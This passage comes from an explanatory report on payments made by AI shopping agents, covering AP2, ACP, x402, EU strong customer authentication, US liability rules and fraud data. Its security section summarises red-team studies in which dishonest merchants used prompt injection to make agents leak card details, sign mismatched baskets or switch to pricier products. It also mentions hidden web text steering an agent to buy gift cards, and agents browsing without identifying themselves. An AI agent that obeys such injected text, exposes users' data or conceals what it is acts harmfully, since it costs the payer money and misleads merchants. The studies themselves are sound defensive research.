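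That key may not be the payer's. If the operator signed for her, the signature proves only that the operator recorded her approval. AP2's documentation calls the resulting evidence "non-repudiable", which seems too strong in this case. She could deny approving anything, and the main evidence against her would come from the operator, which may want to avoid blame.

Even a signature with her own key doesn't show that she understood the terms. The agent drafts the mandates, so if it enters the product code for size 41, she has to notice the mistake on the approval screen. Aviv and colleagues list two related threats. An agent may fill in conditions the user never gave, and the summary on the screen may differ from the fields she signs. In one of their demonstrations, a user asked for a camera costing no more than $50 but approved a mandate with a ceiling of $80. The agent then signed for the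 same camera at $80, which the mandate allowed.

The signatures also can't show that the agent chose well. Google's designers accept this, and they assume in the documentation that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible". (In a prompt injection, text from an outsider changes what an AI system does.) AP2 therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on the user's limits to contain the damage. This is sensible, but it doesn't protect her from bad purchases within those limits. A €120 ceiling stops the agent from paying €139 for boots, but the agent can still buy a poor pair for €118.

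#### Who can use the record in a dispute

AP2 provides evidence for disputes but doesn't set rules for who bears the loss. Its specification also doesn't cover how firms should resolve disputes or how long they should keep the records, so the outcome of a dispute still depends on the law and the card networks' rules.

The record could give the payer a much better claim against the shop. For example, if her mandate allowed only size 42 and the shop accepted an order for size 41, the shop failed to make a check that the specification requires.

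But the same record would count against her if the agent had written size 41 and she had approved it. The shop could show that it sold exactly what her mandate allowed, and she would have to argue that the operator's screen misled her. A fake shop that met all her conditions would also leave a record that looked in order.

Her issuer may not have the Checkout Mandate, the part of the record that describes the goods. The agent and the shop keep it, while the payment firms hold the Payment Mandate. An issuer handling a complaint about size would therefore have to ask for the Checkout Mandate. According to the specification, an automatic way to retrieve it would be very useful, but the current version doesn't include one.

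### Security tests of AP2-style agents

Researchers have tested how far an AP2 agent can go wrong while its records of the buyer's approval remain valid. In what appears to be the earliest published test, *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi and Zhu (2026) built a shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. They manipulated its ranking of products in 100% of attempts and exposed another user's data in 20%. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) later noted in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* that the study used only ten trials of one task, buying basketball shoes, and had no comparison group without an attack.

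Louck and colleagues ran a larger test on the unmodified sample agents that Google publishes with version 0.2. Their core benchmark has 390 attack scenarios and 1,050 harmless ones, and all the users and cards in it are fictional. In each attack, a dishonest merchant tried to mislead the shopping agent. The main results came from two of Google's small Gemini Flash-Lite models:

| What went wrong | Scenarios | Success rate |
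|---|---|---|
| The agent retrieved a description of another user's card, such as its last four digits | 50 | 90% |
| The signed basket didn't match what the shop had displayed | 50 | 56% |
| The agent recommended a more expensive product than it otherwise would have | 90 | 73.3% |

These figures are probably near the upper end of what an attacker could expect. The researchers improved the first two attacks over three rounds, and the figures for those attacks come from the last round. In the first round, the attacks succeeded 32% and 14% of the time. The third figure is for the newer of the two models; the same attack succeeded against the older model only 23.3% of the time.

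The third result is the most worrying for signed mandates because the basket contains a real product at its displayed price. The researchers designed extra checks that compare the signed basket with the shop's listing, and these caught the first two kinds of failure without blocking any harmless purchases. But they rejected none of the 68 baskets in which the agent had switched to a more expensive product, because every field matched the listing.

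Choosing a better model helps, but not predictably. The third attack succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time across seventeen Google models, and Google's larger Pro models were no safer than its small ones. The attack succeeded 41.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.2% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. All three companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

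#### How much the payer's limits help

The main test used the sample agent for human-present purchases, which leaves the mandate's limits empty. The sample for human-absent purchases fills in a list of allowed payees and a maximum amount. Louck and colleagues applied those two limits to outcomes from 27 models. The payee list rejected all 634 attempts to redirect the money. A tight price limit rejected all 534 inflated prices but accepted all 597 baskets with an unwanted extra item, because the total hadn't changed.

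If the payer's instruction is to buy from "any shop", the mandate has no payee list, so she loses the first of these protections. The price limit would still apply, and AP2's item condition should also catch an added item or a different pair of boots if her mandate contains the right product code. The researchers reported results only for the payee and price limits, so it is unclear how well the item condition works in practice.

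They also tested a rule that asks the user to confirm whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest match. It flagged all 68 switched baskets. On harmless requests where the more expensive product was the right choice, it interrupted all 16 users who hadn't stated a budget and none of the 8 who had. The payer's €120 limit would therefore keep the prompt from interrupting her at 3 a.m., but it would also let the agent choose a €118 pair over an equally suitable one at €112.

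#### Google's response and the wider analysis

Louck and colleagues reported the leak of card descriptions to Google's vulnerability reward programme. Google accepted it as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer, but the fix depended on resolving another problem, and the fault was still present when they wrote the paper in September 2026. They disclosed the product-switching results separately, and those were still under review. According to AP2's documentation, a manipulated agent may choose badly, but the limits in the mandate bound the worst case. The tests support this for payees and prices, provided someone sets those limits.

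Aviv and colleagues took a broader approach, cataloguing 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rating eight of them high-risk. They could find no complete public deployment to test, so they demonstrated all eight on a system they had built themselves. The demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed against a real service.

### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

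OpenAI and Stripe announced ACP on 29 September 2025, thirteen days after Google announced AP2. *Protocol Deep Dive*, an online guide that appears to be machine-written and so is a weak source, describes ACP as connecting an AI assistant directly to a shop's checkout and to Stripe's payment system. The assistant pays with a Shared Payment Token, which Stripe limits by merchant, amount and time.

Suppose the payer is chatting with an assistant, sees the boots for €112 and approves the purchase. The shop could receive a token that works only for that shop, for no more than €112 and for a short period. A thief who copied the token couldn't spend it elsewhere, and the shop couldn't use it to charge €150.

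These limits are useful, but they cover only the payment and not the size of the boots, so a token for €112 would also pay for size 41. The shop's order and the chat history might show what she wanted, but neither is a signed statement of her conditions, as AP2's open mandate is. However, ACP requires much less of her, since she needs no digital credential and has no mandate to read.

The token also suits a purchase from a known shop better than an open-ended search. On day 1 there is no merchant to put in it, so the assistant would have to obtain the token on day 19, after finding the shop. The assistant would also need some other proof that she had agreed to let it buy in her absence.

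#### How far the two protocols are in use

Neither OpenAI nor Stripe appears to publish the number of purchases made through ACP. The closest available figure is the $20 million of agent orders that Stripe handled between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. It covers agent orders in general, so it is better treated as an upper limit on ACP's sales through Stripe that weekend than as an estimate.

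AP2 seems to be at an earlier stage. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment by August, and Google's sample agents imitate payment firms instead of moving real money. According to AP2's documentation, the protocol is expected to become critical "in the near future", when users delegate purchases to agents.

PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns that waiting for a single standard to win out may be the biggest mistake merchants could make, because there probably won't be one. The evidence of what a payer approved could then depend on which assistant they used.

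### Can a passkey signature count as SCA?

A passkey can supply both factors, but under PSD2 the payer's issuer must make sure it belongs to her. If she created the passkey with the agent's operator, the issuer cannot independently confirm whose it is. A thief who opened an account with the operator using her card number could also create a passkey, and his signatures would be just as valid as hers. A signature from a key that the issuer neither provided nor verified therefore does not seem to count as SCA on its own, although no regulator or court appears to have ruled on this.

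The answer changes if the issuer enrols the key itself, or checks the payer's identity before linking the key to her account. The issuer could also rely on another firm's check under a contract, which the coming Payment Services Regulation requires to be an outsourcing agreement. In each case, the issuer must still receive enough evidence to know that the check succeeded for this payment.

AP2 could support such an arrangement. An example in its documentation uses a digital payment credential containing the last four digits of a card. If the payer's bank issued that credential to her wallet, the bank would know whose key had signed. The documentation mentions trusting a passkey directly, without a credential, only as a model others might explore in future.

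The European Union's digital identity wallets are another possible source of trusted keys. McConvey (2026) reports in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* that the WE BUILD project and the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, see these wallets as a foundation for trust in agents. A wallet could identify the payer, but her bank would still have to link that identity to the right account.

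### Can a price ceiling satisfy dynamic linking?

AP2's closed Payment Mandate comes close to what dynamic linking requires. It contains an exact amount and payee, and changing either after signing invalidates the signature. If the payer approves the mandate herself with a key her issuer can verify, it could probably serve as the required link.

On day 19, however, the agent signs the closed mandate, and its signature doesn't authenticate the payer. She has signed only the open mandate, which has a maximum of €119.99 and no payee. That maximum can limit her consent, but it can't satisfy dynamic linking, because her signature isn't specific to €112 or to the shop.

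She might get closer by naming one shop on day 1 and agreeing to let her bank block exactly €119.99, as hotel guests do. Nobody seems to have tested this for an agent's purchase. The block would also tie up her money while the agent searched, and few people would accept that for boots they might never buy.

ACP's token has the same weakness if its limit is a maximum rather than the exact price. Even a token limited to exactly €112 at a named shop doesn't show that two factors verified the payer. The issuer can run an ordinary 3DS check alongside either protocol, and AP2 explicitly allows for this. A payer who is asleep can't complete that check, so the payment would need an exemption.

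### What the FIDO Alliance is standardising

Google has handed further development of AP2's specification to the FIDO Alliance. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced on 28 April that it had received AP2 from Google and Verifiable Intent from Mastercard, and that two working groups would develop standards for agents. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group, which is writing specifications for purchases that agents start. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the authentication group. The announced contributions did not include ACP, the protocol from OpenAI and Stripe.

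According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the authentication group wants users to be able to let an agent sign in for them without sharing a password or PIN, and to revoke that access later. The payments group is working on how users set limits for an agent and how other firms verify those limits.

The Alliance does not appear to have published finished specifications for agent payments by early December 2026. In September its chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, still described the basic problem as unresolved. He asked in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) who or what is behind a transaction an agent starts, and how anyone could confirm it.

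A common standard could make the passkey problem easier to solve. If every operator produced the same kind of proof of who approved a mandate, an issuer could check it without building a separate connection to each operator. The issuer would still need a reliable link between the key and its customer. The Alliance also can't change the requirement for a specific amount and payee, so the EBA would have to write an exemption before a €119.99 ceiling could replace the payer's approval on day 19.

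## United States cards and stablecoin wallets: payments with no general two-factor rule

No general US law requires two factors for a payment, so an American who sends an AI agent to buy walking boots needs no exemption from SCA. Federal consumer law sets out who bears the loss when a payment goes wrong, but banks, card networks and shops choose their own checks. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer tries to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Payments from a stablecoin wallet can be made without a bank, and software that holds the wallet's key can spend the tokens in it without anyone's approval.

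### How US law allocates losses

Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's account, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets both. Neither regulation requires a bank to check a fingerprint or send a code before a one-off purchase. Regulation E does require a signed or similarly authenticated authorisation for transfers that recur at regular intervals, such as gym fees. Bank supervisors expect stronger checks on risky online access, but a shop can still charge a card using only the details printed on it.

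Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it "without actual authority" and the consumer received no benefit from it. The definition, which BankersOnline's *Part 1005* reproduces, excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the "access device", unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, access devices include debit cards, PINs and other means of starting a transfer. A token that lets an agent spend from her account would probably count too.

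The same commentary covers a family member or co-worker who has the consumer's card and permission to use it, but spends more than the consumer agreed to. The consumer is "fully liable" until she notifies the bank. The CFPB wrote the example with people in mind, but it also fits an AI agent that exceeds its spending limit fairly well.

If a transfer is unauthorised, the consumer's loss depends mainly on how quickly she reports it. America's Credit Unions' *Back to Basics* says that after a card is lost or stolen, she can lose at most $50 from transfers made up to two business days after she learns of the loss, and at most $500 in total if transfers continue after that. There is no limit for transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sent the statement showing the first unauthorised transfer. Carelessness, such as writing a PIN on a debit card (the CFPB's example), doesn't raise these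 limits. A consumer who does this and has her card stolen has more protection than one who gives her PIN to an agent that overspends.

Regulation Z uses a broader idea of authority. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, use of a credit card is unauthorised only if the user lacked "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. Actual authority is permission the cardholder gave. Implied authority follows from that permission or from the circumstances, and apparent authority exists when her conduct reasonably leads others to believe that she gave permission. State law determines whether any of these exists. As under Regulation E, a cardholder who hands over her card is liable for use beyond the authority she gave until she notifies the issuer.

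If a card is used without authorisation, the most a cardholder can lose is $50, or the value the user obtained before she notified the issuer if that is less. The issuer may charge her this amount only if it has provided a way to identify the card's user, such as a signature, a fingerprint or electronic confirmation. A typed card number does not identify the user, so she usually loses nothing when somebody orders online with only her number. US law therefore gives the issuer a small financial reason to identify the user, whereas EU law requires the PSP to authenticate the payer whether or not this saves money.

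### The walking boots in dollars

Suppose the payer gives her agent a card and tells it to buy the boots in size 42 for less than $120 within 30 days. The likely results under the two regulations are:

| What happens | Debit card (Regulation E) | Credit card (Regulation Z) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys size 41 for $112 | She pays | She pays, unless she can dispute the goods |
| The agent pays $139 for the right boots | She pays | She pays |
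| She tells her bank on day 10 to stop the agent, and it pays on day 19 | Unauthorised, if she doesn't keep the boots | Unauthorised, if she doesn't keep the boots |
| A thief steals her card details from the operator and spends with them | Unauthorised, so her loss is limited if she reports it in time | Unauthorised, and she normally pays nothing |
| Hidden text on a web page makes the agent buy gift cards for an attacker | Unclear, but she may well have to pay | Unclear, but her case is stronger |
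| A fake shop meets all her conditions and sends nothing | Probably authorised | Probably authorised, but she can dispute the non-delivery |

The $139 purchase shows the difference from Europe most clearly. Her issuer would very likely have to refund it in the EU, but in the United States she bears the cost of the agent's mistake because she let it use her card. Cancelling the instruction in the agent's app on day 10 wouldn't be enough to change this, because both regulations refer to notice to the bank or card issuer.

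#### When the agent buys the wrong pair

The law firm Goodwin, in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), considers disputes between a user and her bank largely settled. It says that a user who gives her credentials to somebody else, "human or AI", is responsible for the resulting payments unless she had notified the bank or the bank had breached its own security procedures. The firm sees more risk in disputes between the user and the platform that pays for her. If the agent misread "size 42", her best claim may therefore be against the agent's operator, under a contract that the operator wrote.

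A credit card gives her slightly more protection. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, Mondaq's reprint of the alert, adds that a consumer can dispute a credit card purchase if she did not accept the goods or the shop did not deliver them as agreed. The shop delivered what the agent ordered, so she would probably have to refuse the boots or return them and argue that she never accepted them.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that Regulation E would leave consumers without their usual dispute rights if an agent ordered the wrong item or quantity, and wants the CFPB to update it. The gap is real, but the argument slightly overstates the protection Regulation E gives ordinary debit payments. Consumers also have no general right under Regulation E to dispute the quality or size of goods they buy themselves, and debit cardholders mostly rely on the card networks' dispute rules for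 that.

Some lawyers for banks fear the opposite result. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may unwittingly cover the losses from agents' mistakes, because the "errors" they must correct include incorrect transfers as well as unauthorised ones. This seems unlikely in the case of the wrong boots. The transfer itself was correct, because the bank sent the $112 that the shop asked for.

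#### When somebody deceives the agent

The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), a trade body for retail banks, concluded after a symposium with technology companies, merchants and consumer advocates that it is unclear how the existing rules apply to agents' payments. That conclusion is fair for cases of deception, even if Goodwin is right about simple overspending.

The commentary on Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if a fraudster obtained the access device from the consumer. An attacker who hides text on a web page gets the agent to use the device without ever obtaining it. The commentary on Regulation Z is slightly wider and includes anyone who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. A credit cardholder could therefore argue that the attacker initiated the gift card purchase through the agent. A debit cardholder would have to make the same argument from Regulation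 E's general definition of an unauthorised transfer, without that phrase to support it.

Both regulations also refer to a "person" who makes the payment, and an agent is software. That probably won't free the payer from liability if the agent overspends. If the agent is only her tool, she made the payment herself. If the person is instead the company that runs the agent, she gave that company access to her card. The distinction would help her only if it let her identify an attacker as the person who started the payment.

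Before making a credit cardholder pay for a disputed purchase, the issuer must reasonably investigate her claim. The CFPB suggests checking whether the purchase fits her usual pattern, where the goods went, and what she knows about the person who used the card and that person's authority. Gift cards sent to a stranger would support her claim, while boots delivered to her home would not. None of these checks shows what she asked the agent to buy. Panellists discussed this problem at a banking conference in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

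### What American regulators have said

The CFPB does not appear to have issued a rule or interpretation on payments by AI agents. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it proposed an interpretation that would have reinforced consumers' rights under Regulation E when they use newer digital payment services, Payments Dive reported. The agency withdrew the proposal that May. Later in 2025 it asked for views on who may make requests on a consumer's behalf, but that consultation concerned access to financial data.

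The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces general consumer protection law, has been more direct. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson said in September that businesses using AI agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong. His statement should worry an operator whose agent misleads its customers, but it doesn't settle whether a bank should refund the $139.

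Banks have started to use their contract terms to put losses caused by AI agents on customers. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported on 8 December that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents into their accounts. Federal law bars a bank from making consumers waive their rights under the statute behind Regulation E. When an agent simply overspends, the regulation already puts the loss on the customer, so such terms add little. They matter more where the law is unclear, such as when an attacker deceives the agent, because customers who read in their contract that they bear the loss may never file a claim.

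Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that major banks are moving to block AI agents from customer accounts and that lawyers expect litigation. In September, a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security, according to Revell (2026), in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*.

### Shopping through the customer's own login

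An agent can buy without the card number if the payer is already logged in to a shop that has it stored. The agent can search, fill the basket and press the Buy button in her account, and the shop charges the stored card. The payment looks to the issuer like another order from a familiar shop.

Amazon is trying to stop one such agent, the optional assistant in Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. The assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon's complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet designed to evade it. Amazon sued in November. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for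 failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person.

In March 2026 a federal judge barred Perplexity from using agents to reach the protected parts of Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order within days, before it took full effect, and threw it out on 4 August.

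The decision depended on how Comet works. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the browser runs on the user's own computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers don't contact Amazon's. The federal anti-hacking statute punishes intentionally "accessing" a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that it was the user who accessed Amazon. They described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Amazon's claim under California's similar statute failed for the same reason.

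The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for shopping with an agent. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026), they added that a ban would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

The court said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, such as tort claims. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint eleven days later. The complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The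 case is back in the district court, which does not appear to have ruled on the new complaint.

Amazon has also blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta said at launch that Muse can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them. Even if Meta is right, the customer has arguably still furnished an access device under Regulation E, because the exclusion depends on what she handed over, not whether the software could read it.

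None of this litigation concerns whether a payer approved a payment, but the ruling could still influence payment disputes. A bank might cite it to argue that the customer made every purchase herself, using the agent as a tool. The court limited its holding to "access" under the anti-hacking statute, so the bank would be arguing by analogy rather than from precedent. The analogy is weaker for an agent that runs in a data centre and logs in from there, because the user's own computer then plays a much smaller part in the purchase.

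For the same purchase in the EU, the issuer would have to authenticate the customer or rely on an exemption. An American issuer can authenticate her too, but it may decide that preventing fraud this way isn't worth the lost sales.

### x402: software that pays for a web page

The x402 protocol lets an agent pay a web server directly, with no card or customer account. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, introduced it in May 2025. It is named after status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved decades ago and sites rarely used.

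Suppose the boots agent wants a price history from a data service that charges two cents per request. The payment would work roughly like this:

1. The agent requests the data from the service's web server.
2. The server answers with code 402 and its terms, which include the price, the stablecoin and blockchain it accepts, and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet software checks the price against any spending limit. It then signs an authorisation to transfer two cents to that address, with an expiry time and a number that prevents anyone from using the authorisation twice.
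4. The agent repeats its request with the signed authorisation attached.
5. The server checks the signature and the wallet's balance, or asks an outside firm called a facilitator to do so. One of them submits the transfer to the blockchain.
6. The server sends the data and a receipt.

The whole exchange can take a few seconds. The signature resembles dynamic linking in that it is valid only for one amount and one recipient, but it proves only that a person or program controlled the wallet's key. If the agent holds the key, the payer's only approval came earlier, when she put money into the wallet and perhaps limited how fast the agent could spend it.

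The law firm Fenwick notes in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that agents' payments need a way to verify that the user gave the agent authority to pay. The basic x402 exchange doesn't provide one. It only confirms that the payment is valid, which is usually enough for a seller charging two cents for data.

A payer who controls her own stablecoin wallet bears almost all the risk. Once the blockchain has recorded a transfer, no issuer can charge it back, and a refund depends on the recipient's goodwill. Regulation E gives her little protection because its duties fall on financial institutions, and a wallet she controls herself doesn't involve one. Her main protection is that she can lose only the wallet's balance, so if a hijacked agent empties a wallet holding $50, she loses $50. The reserved sum under India's UPI Reserve Pay limits losses in a similar way, though there a bank enforces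 the limits.

The number of x402 payments, which anyone can count on the public blockchain, is a poor guide to what agents buy. An operator can pay itself from one wallet to another at very little cost, developers' tests look the same as purchases, and one task may generate hundreds of two-cent payments. In October 2025, much of a sudden jump in x402 transactions came from people buying PING, a speculative token that its creators distributed through the protocol. A rise in the totals therefore can't show that shoppers' agents are switching from cards to stablecoins.

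### The EBA insists on SCA for custodial wallets

The EU's cryptocurrency law, MiCA, classifies a stablecoin tied to a single official currency as an "e-money token" and treats it as electronic money, so PSD2 can apply to payments with it. This left crypto firms unsure whether they needed a payments licence as well as a crypto licence. The EBA's *Opinion on the interplay between PSD2 and MiCA* (June 2025) addressed this question in advice to national supervisors.

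The EBA advised supervisors to treat a firm as providing a payment service if it holds or transfers e-money tokens for clients. A custodial wallet, in which the provider controls the key, counts as a payment account if it is in the client's name and can send tokens to third parties and receive them. The EBA said supervisors could give low priority to several PSD2 rules, including those on open banking and on disclosing charges, but should insist on SCA whenever a client opens a custodial wallet or starts a transfer of e-money tokens.

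The EBA argued that the same risks call for the same safeguards whether a payment uses a blockchain or a bank's systems, and that consumers can't be expected to know which law protects them. However, it did not treat exchanging tokens for ordinary money or other crypto-assets as a payment, so its advice doesn't cover those exchanges. An agent that buys bitcoin through an exchange when the price falls may therefore face no SCA requirement under PSD2 for that purchase, although an agent that pays a shop from the same account would face one.

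The follow-up, the EBA's *Opinion on the end of the transition period under the NAL* (2026), affects which firms must apply SCA, though it does not discuss SCA. More than 100 crypto firms had applied for a payments licence or approached supervisors about one. From 2 March 2026, firms that had not applied were to stop the services that required one and drop the clients who used them. The EBA also reminded supervisors that transferring e-money tokens for a client can be a payment service even if her wallet doesn't qualify as a payment account or she is sending the tokens to herself.

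An agent buying the boots from a custodial wallet would face the same obstacle as with a card. The treatment of small payments is less clear. If the low-value exemption applies to e-money tokens in the same way, a provider that counts payments must authenticate the payer again after five in a row, which would make x402 useless for an agent that buys data all day. A provider that tracks the total amount instead could let the agent make about 5,000 two-cent payments before reaching €100.

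### Wallets that no provider controls

The duty to apply SCA falls on payment service providers (PSPs). If the payer keeps her wallet's key on her own laptop and runs her agent there too, no firm makes the transfer for her, so no one has to apply SCA. The EBA's advice concerns firms that serve clients and doesn't make a private individual a PSP.

This gap is smaller than it looks, because many consumer agents run on their operator's servers, and an operator that stores the wallet's key there may control its customers' tokens. Under MiCA, controlling clients' keys is custody, which requires a licence, and the EBA would then expect SCA. Some wallets split the key between the user and a provider so that neither can pay alone. Whether the provider controls the tokens may then depend on technical details that supervisors have not yet examined publicly.

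A facilitator in the x402 exchange could also be regulated because it submits the transfer, but it looks closer to a technical service provider than to the payer's PSP. It normally works for the seller, never holds the payer's money and can't change the amount or the recipient. It also has no relationship with the payer through which it could check her fingerprint.

However, the payer usually has to move tokens into her agent's wallet first. If she transfers €50 from a custodial wallet, the February opinion suggests that this is a payment transaction even though both wallets are hers, and the provider should authenticate her for it. She knows the exact amount and destination at that point, so dynamic linking works as intended. But she doesn't know what the €50 will buy, and she won't have to approve anything again until the money runs out.

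### Are agents leaving authenticated payments behind?

The American evidence doesn't show that strong customer authentication (SCA) has pushed agents away from payments that require it. The public figures on agents' purchases come mostly from American companies, but American firms often launch at home first, partly because of language, existing customers and a single large market. Showing that SCA was the cause would require comparing similar services inside and outside Europe, or finding operators that had moved their European customers to another way of paying. No such comparison appears to exist.

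Firms still check payments without a legal requirement. Visa and Mastercard offer the same passkeys and agent tokens to American issuers, and shops that authenticate a purchase can shift fraud losses to the issuer. Banks are blocking agents they can't identify, and Amazon objects to Muse partly because it doesn't identify itself. These firms want to avoid losses or keep control of their customers, so they use authentication where it benefits them. They have less reason to protect a payer whose agent spends $139, because she already bears the loss.

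Most x402 payments also seem to be new business rather than purchases that used to go through SCA. Card fees usually include a fixed charge of several cents or more, so few sellers would have accepted a card for two cents' worth of data. The protocol grew among developers who wanted to charge software for access, a market that had little to do with SCA.

The self-custody wallet is different, because a European payer can use it today. She can authenticate once to fund it and then let her agent spend without further checks, which is in effect a way around the rule. This is reasonable for a few euros of data, because her possible loss is small. It is a poor choice for the boots, because she would give up PSD2's refund for unauthorised payments and the card networks' chargeback to avoid one tap on her phone. Operators could make this more attractive with discounts, since a shop that receives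 stablecoins avoids card fees and chargebacks. If operators began steering European shoppers towards such wallets for ordinary goods, that would be much stronger evidence of a move away from authenticated payments than any count of x402 transactions.

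## Does approval protect the payer? Evidence from fraud data and experiments

Asking a payer to approve a payment is worth the interruption only if it stops enough bad payments. European fraud figures suggest that strong customer authentication (SCA) works fairly well against thieves who steal card details, but poorly against scammers who talk the payer into approving. In experiments, many people approved transfers or computer commands that somebody had tampered with, and they grew less careful as the requests piled up. AI agents made mistakes of their own, many of which an approval screen wouldn't reveal.

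### Card fraud with and without SCA

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the EBA and the European Central Bank (ECB), has the fullest figures for the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Fraud there totalled €4.2 billion in 2024, about 0.002% of the value of all payments.

Card payments without SCA had twice the fraud rate of those with it when the shop's acquirer was in the EEA. When the acquirer was outside the EEA, the fraud rate without SCA was three times the rate with it by value, and four times by number of payments.

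SCA is well suited to stopping the usual kind of card fraud. Remote payments, such as online purchases, made up about 28% of card spending in 2024 but 83% of card fraud by value. More than half of remote fraud involved stolen card details. A thief who has only the card number cannot complete a payment when the bank asks for the owner's phone and fingerprint.

The data also show how much fraud occurs on each route that avoids SCA:

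| Why the remote card payment had no SCA | Fraud rate by value, second half of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Trusted beneficiary | 0.02% |
| Low risk, after transaction risk analysis | 0.08% |
| Low value | 0.11% |
| Merchant-initiated transaction | 0.12% |
| Recurring payment of a fixed amount | 0.13% |
| Other reasons, such as a PSP outside the EEA | 0.16% |

For comparison, the rate for all remote card payments in 2024, with and without SCA, was 0.091%.

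Of the exemptions, only the low-risk one could cover €112 boots from an unknown shop. A fraud rate of 0.08% means about 9 cents of fraud for every €112 spent, slightly below the average for remote card payments. The figures don't separate agents' purchases from other payments, so the rate for agents could be quite different.

Fraud data on the exemption for payments to trusted beneficiaries are mixed. These payments look safest, which seems to favour agents that buy only from shops the payer has chosen, but their fraud rate was 0.19% as recently as the second half of 2022. For credit transfers, the exemption had a higher fraud rate than transfers as a whole, possibly because a scammer who persuades a payer to add him to her list can then receive more payments without another check.

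### Why the comparison doesn't isolate SCA's effect

Banks don't choose at random which payments to authenticate, so the twofold difference doesn't show that SCA halves card fraud. In 2024, around 29% of remote card payments without SCA used the low-risk exemption, which means a PSP had already screened them. These payments would probably have less fraud than average even if no payments were authenticated, so for them the comparison understates the benefit of SCA.

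Foreign payments could bias the comparison the other way. A foreign shop that never asks for SCA may also be lax about other checks, and thieves may target it for that reason. Its higher fraud rate would then reflect the kind of shop as well as the lack of SCA.

The comparison also seems to combine in-shop and online payments. Contactless payments mostly skip SCA, and their fraud rate rounds to 0.00%, so they lower the average for unauthenticated payments. Comparing only online purchases might give a quite different ratio.

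The EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters also respond to the rules by targeting payments likely to fall under common exemptions. If a thief who can't pass SCA at one shop moves to another that doesn't require it, the fraud rate falls for authenticated payments and rises for the rest, while total fraud stays the same.

The raw figures can be misleading for credit transfers, where fraud rates were higher with SCA than without it. The EBA and ECB explain that banks typically authenticate the larger and riskier transfers. The exempt ones include transfers between a customer's own accounts, which offer a thief very little.

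The European card figures make it likely that SCA reduces theft, but they can't show by how much. A sudden rule change for one kind of payment, such as India's in October 2021, would be a better test if banks published fraud rates from before and after it.

### Scams that the payer approves

SCA does much less when the payer approves the fraudulent payment. In 2024, fraudsters manipulated the payer into starting the transfer in 74% of credit-transfer fraud by value, up from 65% in 2023. Total credit-transfer fraud also rose by 24%, to €2.5 billion, so losses involving manipulation grew from roughly €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion. A caller might pose as the victim's bank and tell her to move her savings to a "safe" account. Her app shows the correct amount and payee, and she approves the transfer because she believes the caller.

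The EBA (2025) concluded that SCA remains effective against the types of fraud it was designed for, but that manipulation of payers will require new measures.

Newer figures from Belgium support the same conclusion. The Brussels Times' *Fraudulent bank transactions cost Belgians €369 million in 2025* (2026) reported that the number of fraudulent transfers rose about 47% in 2025, to roughly 128,000, and that victims lost €307 million. The criminals often posed as banks or companies and convinced people to send the money themselves.

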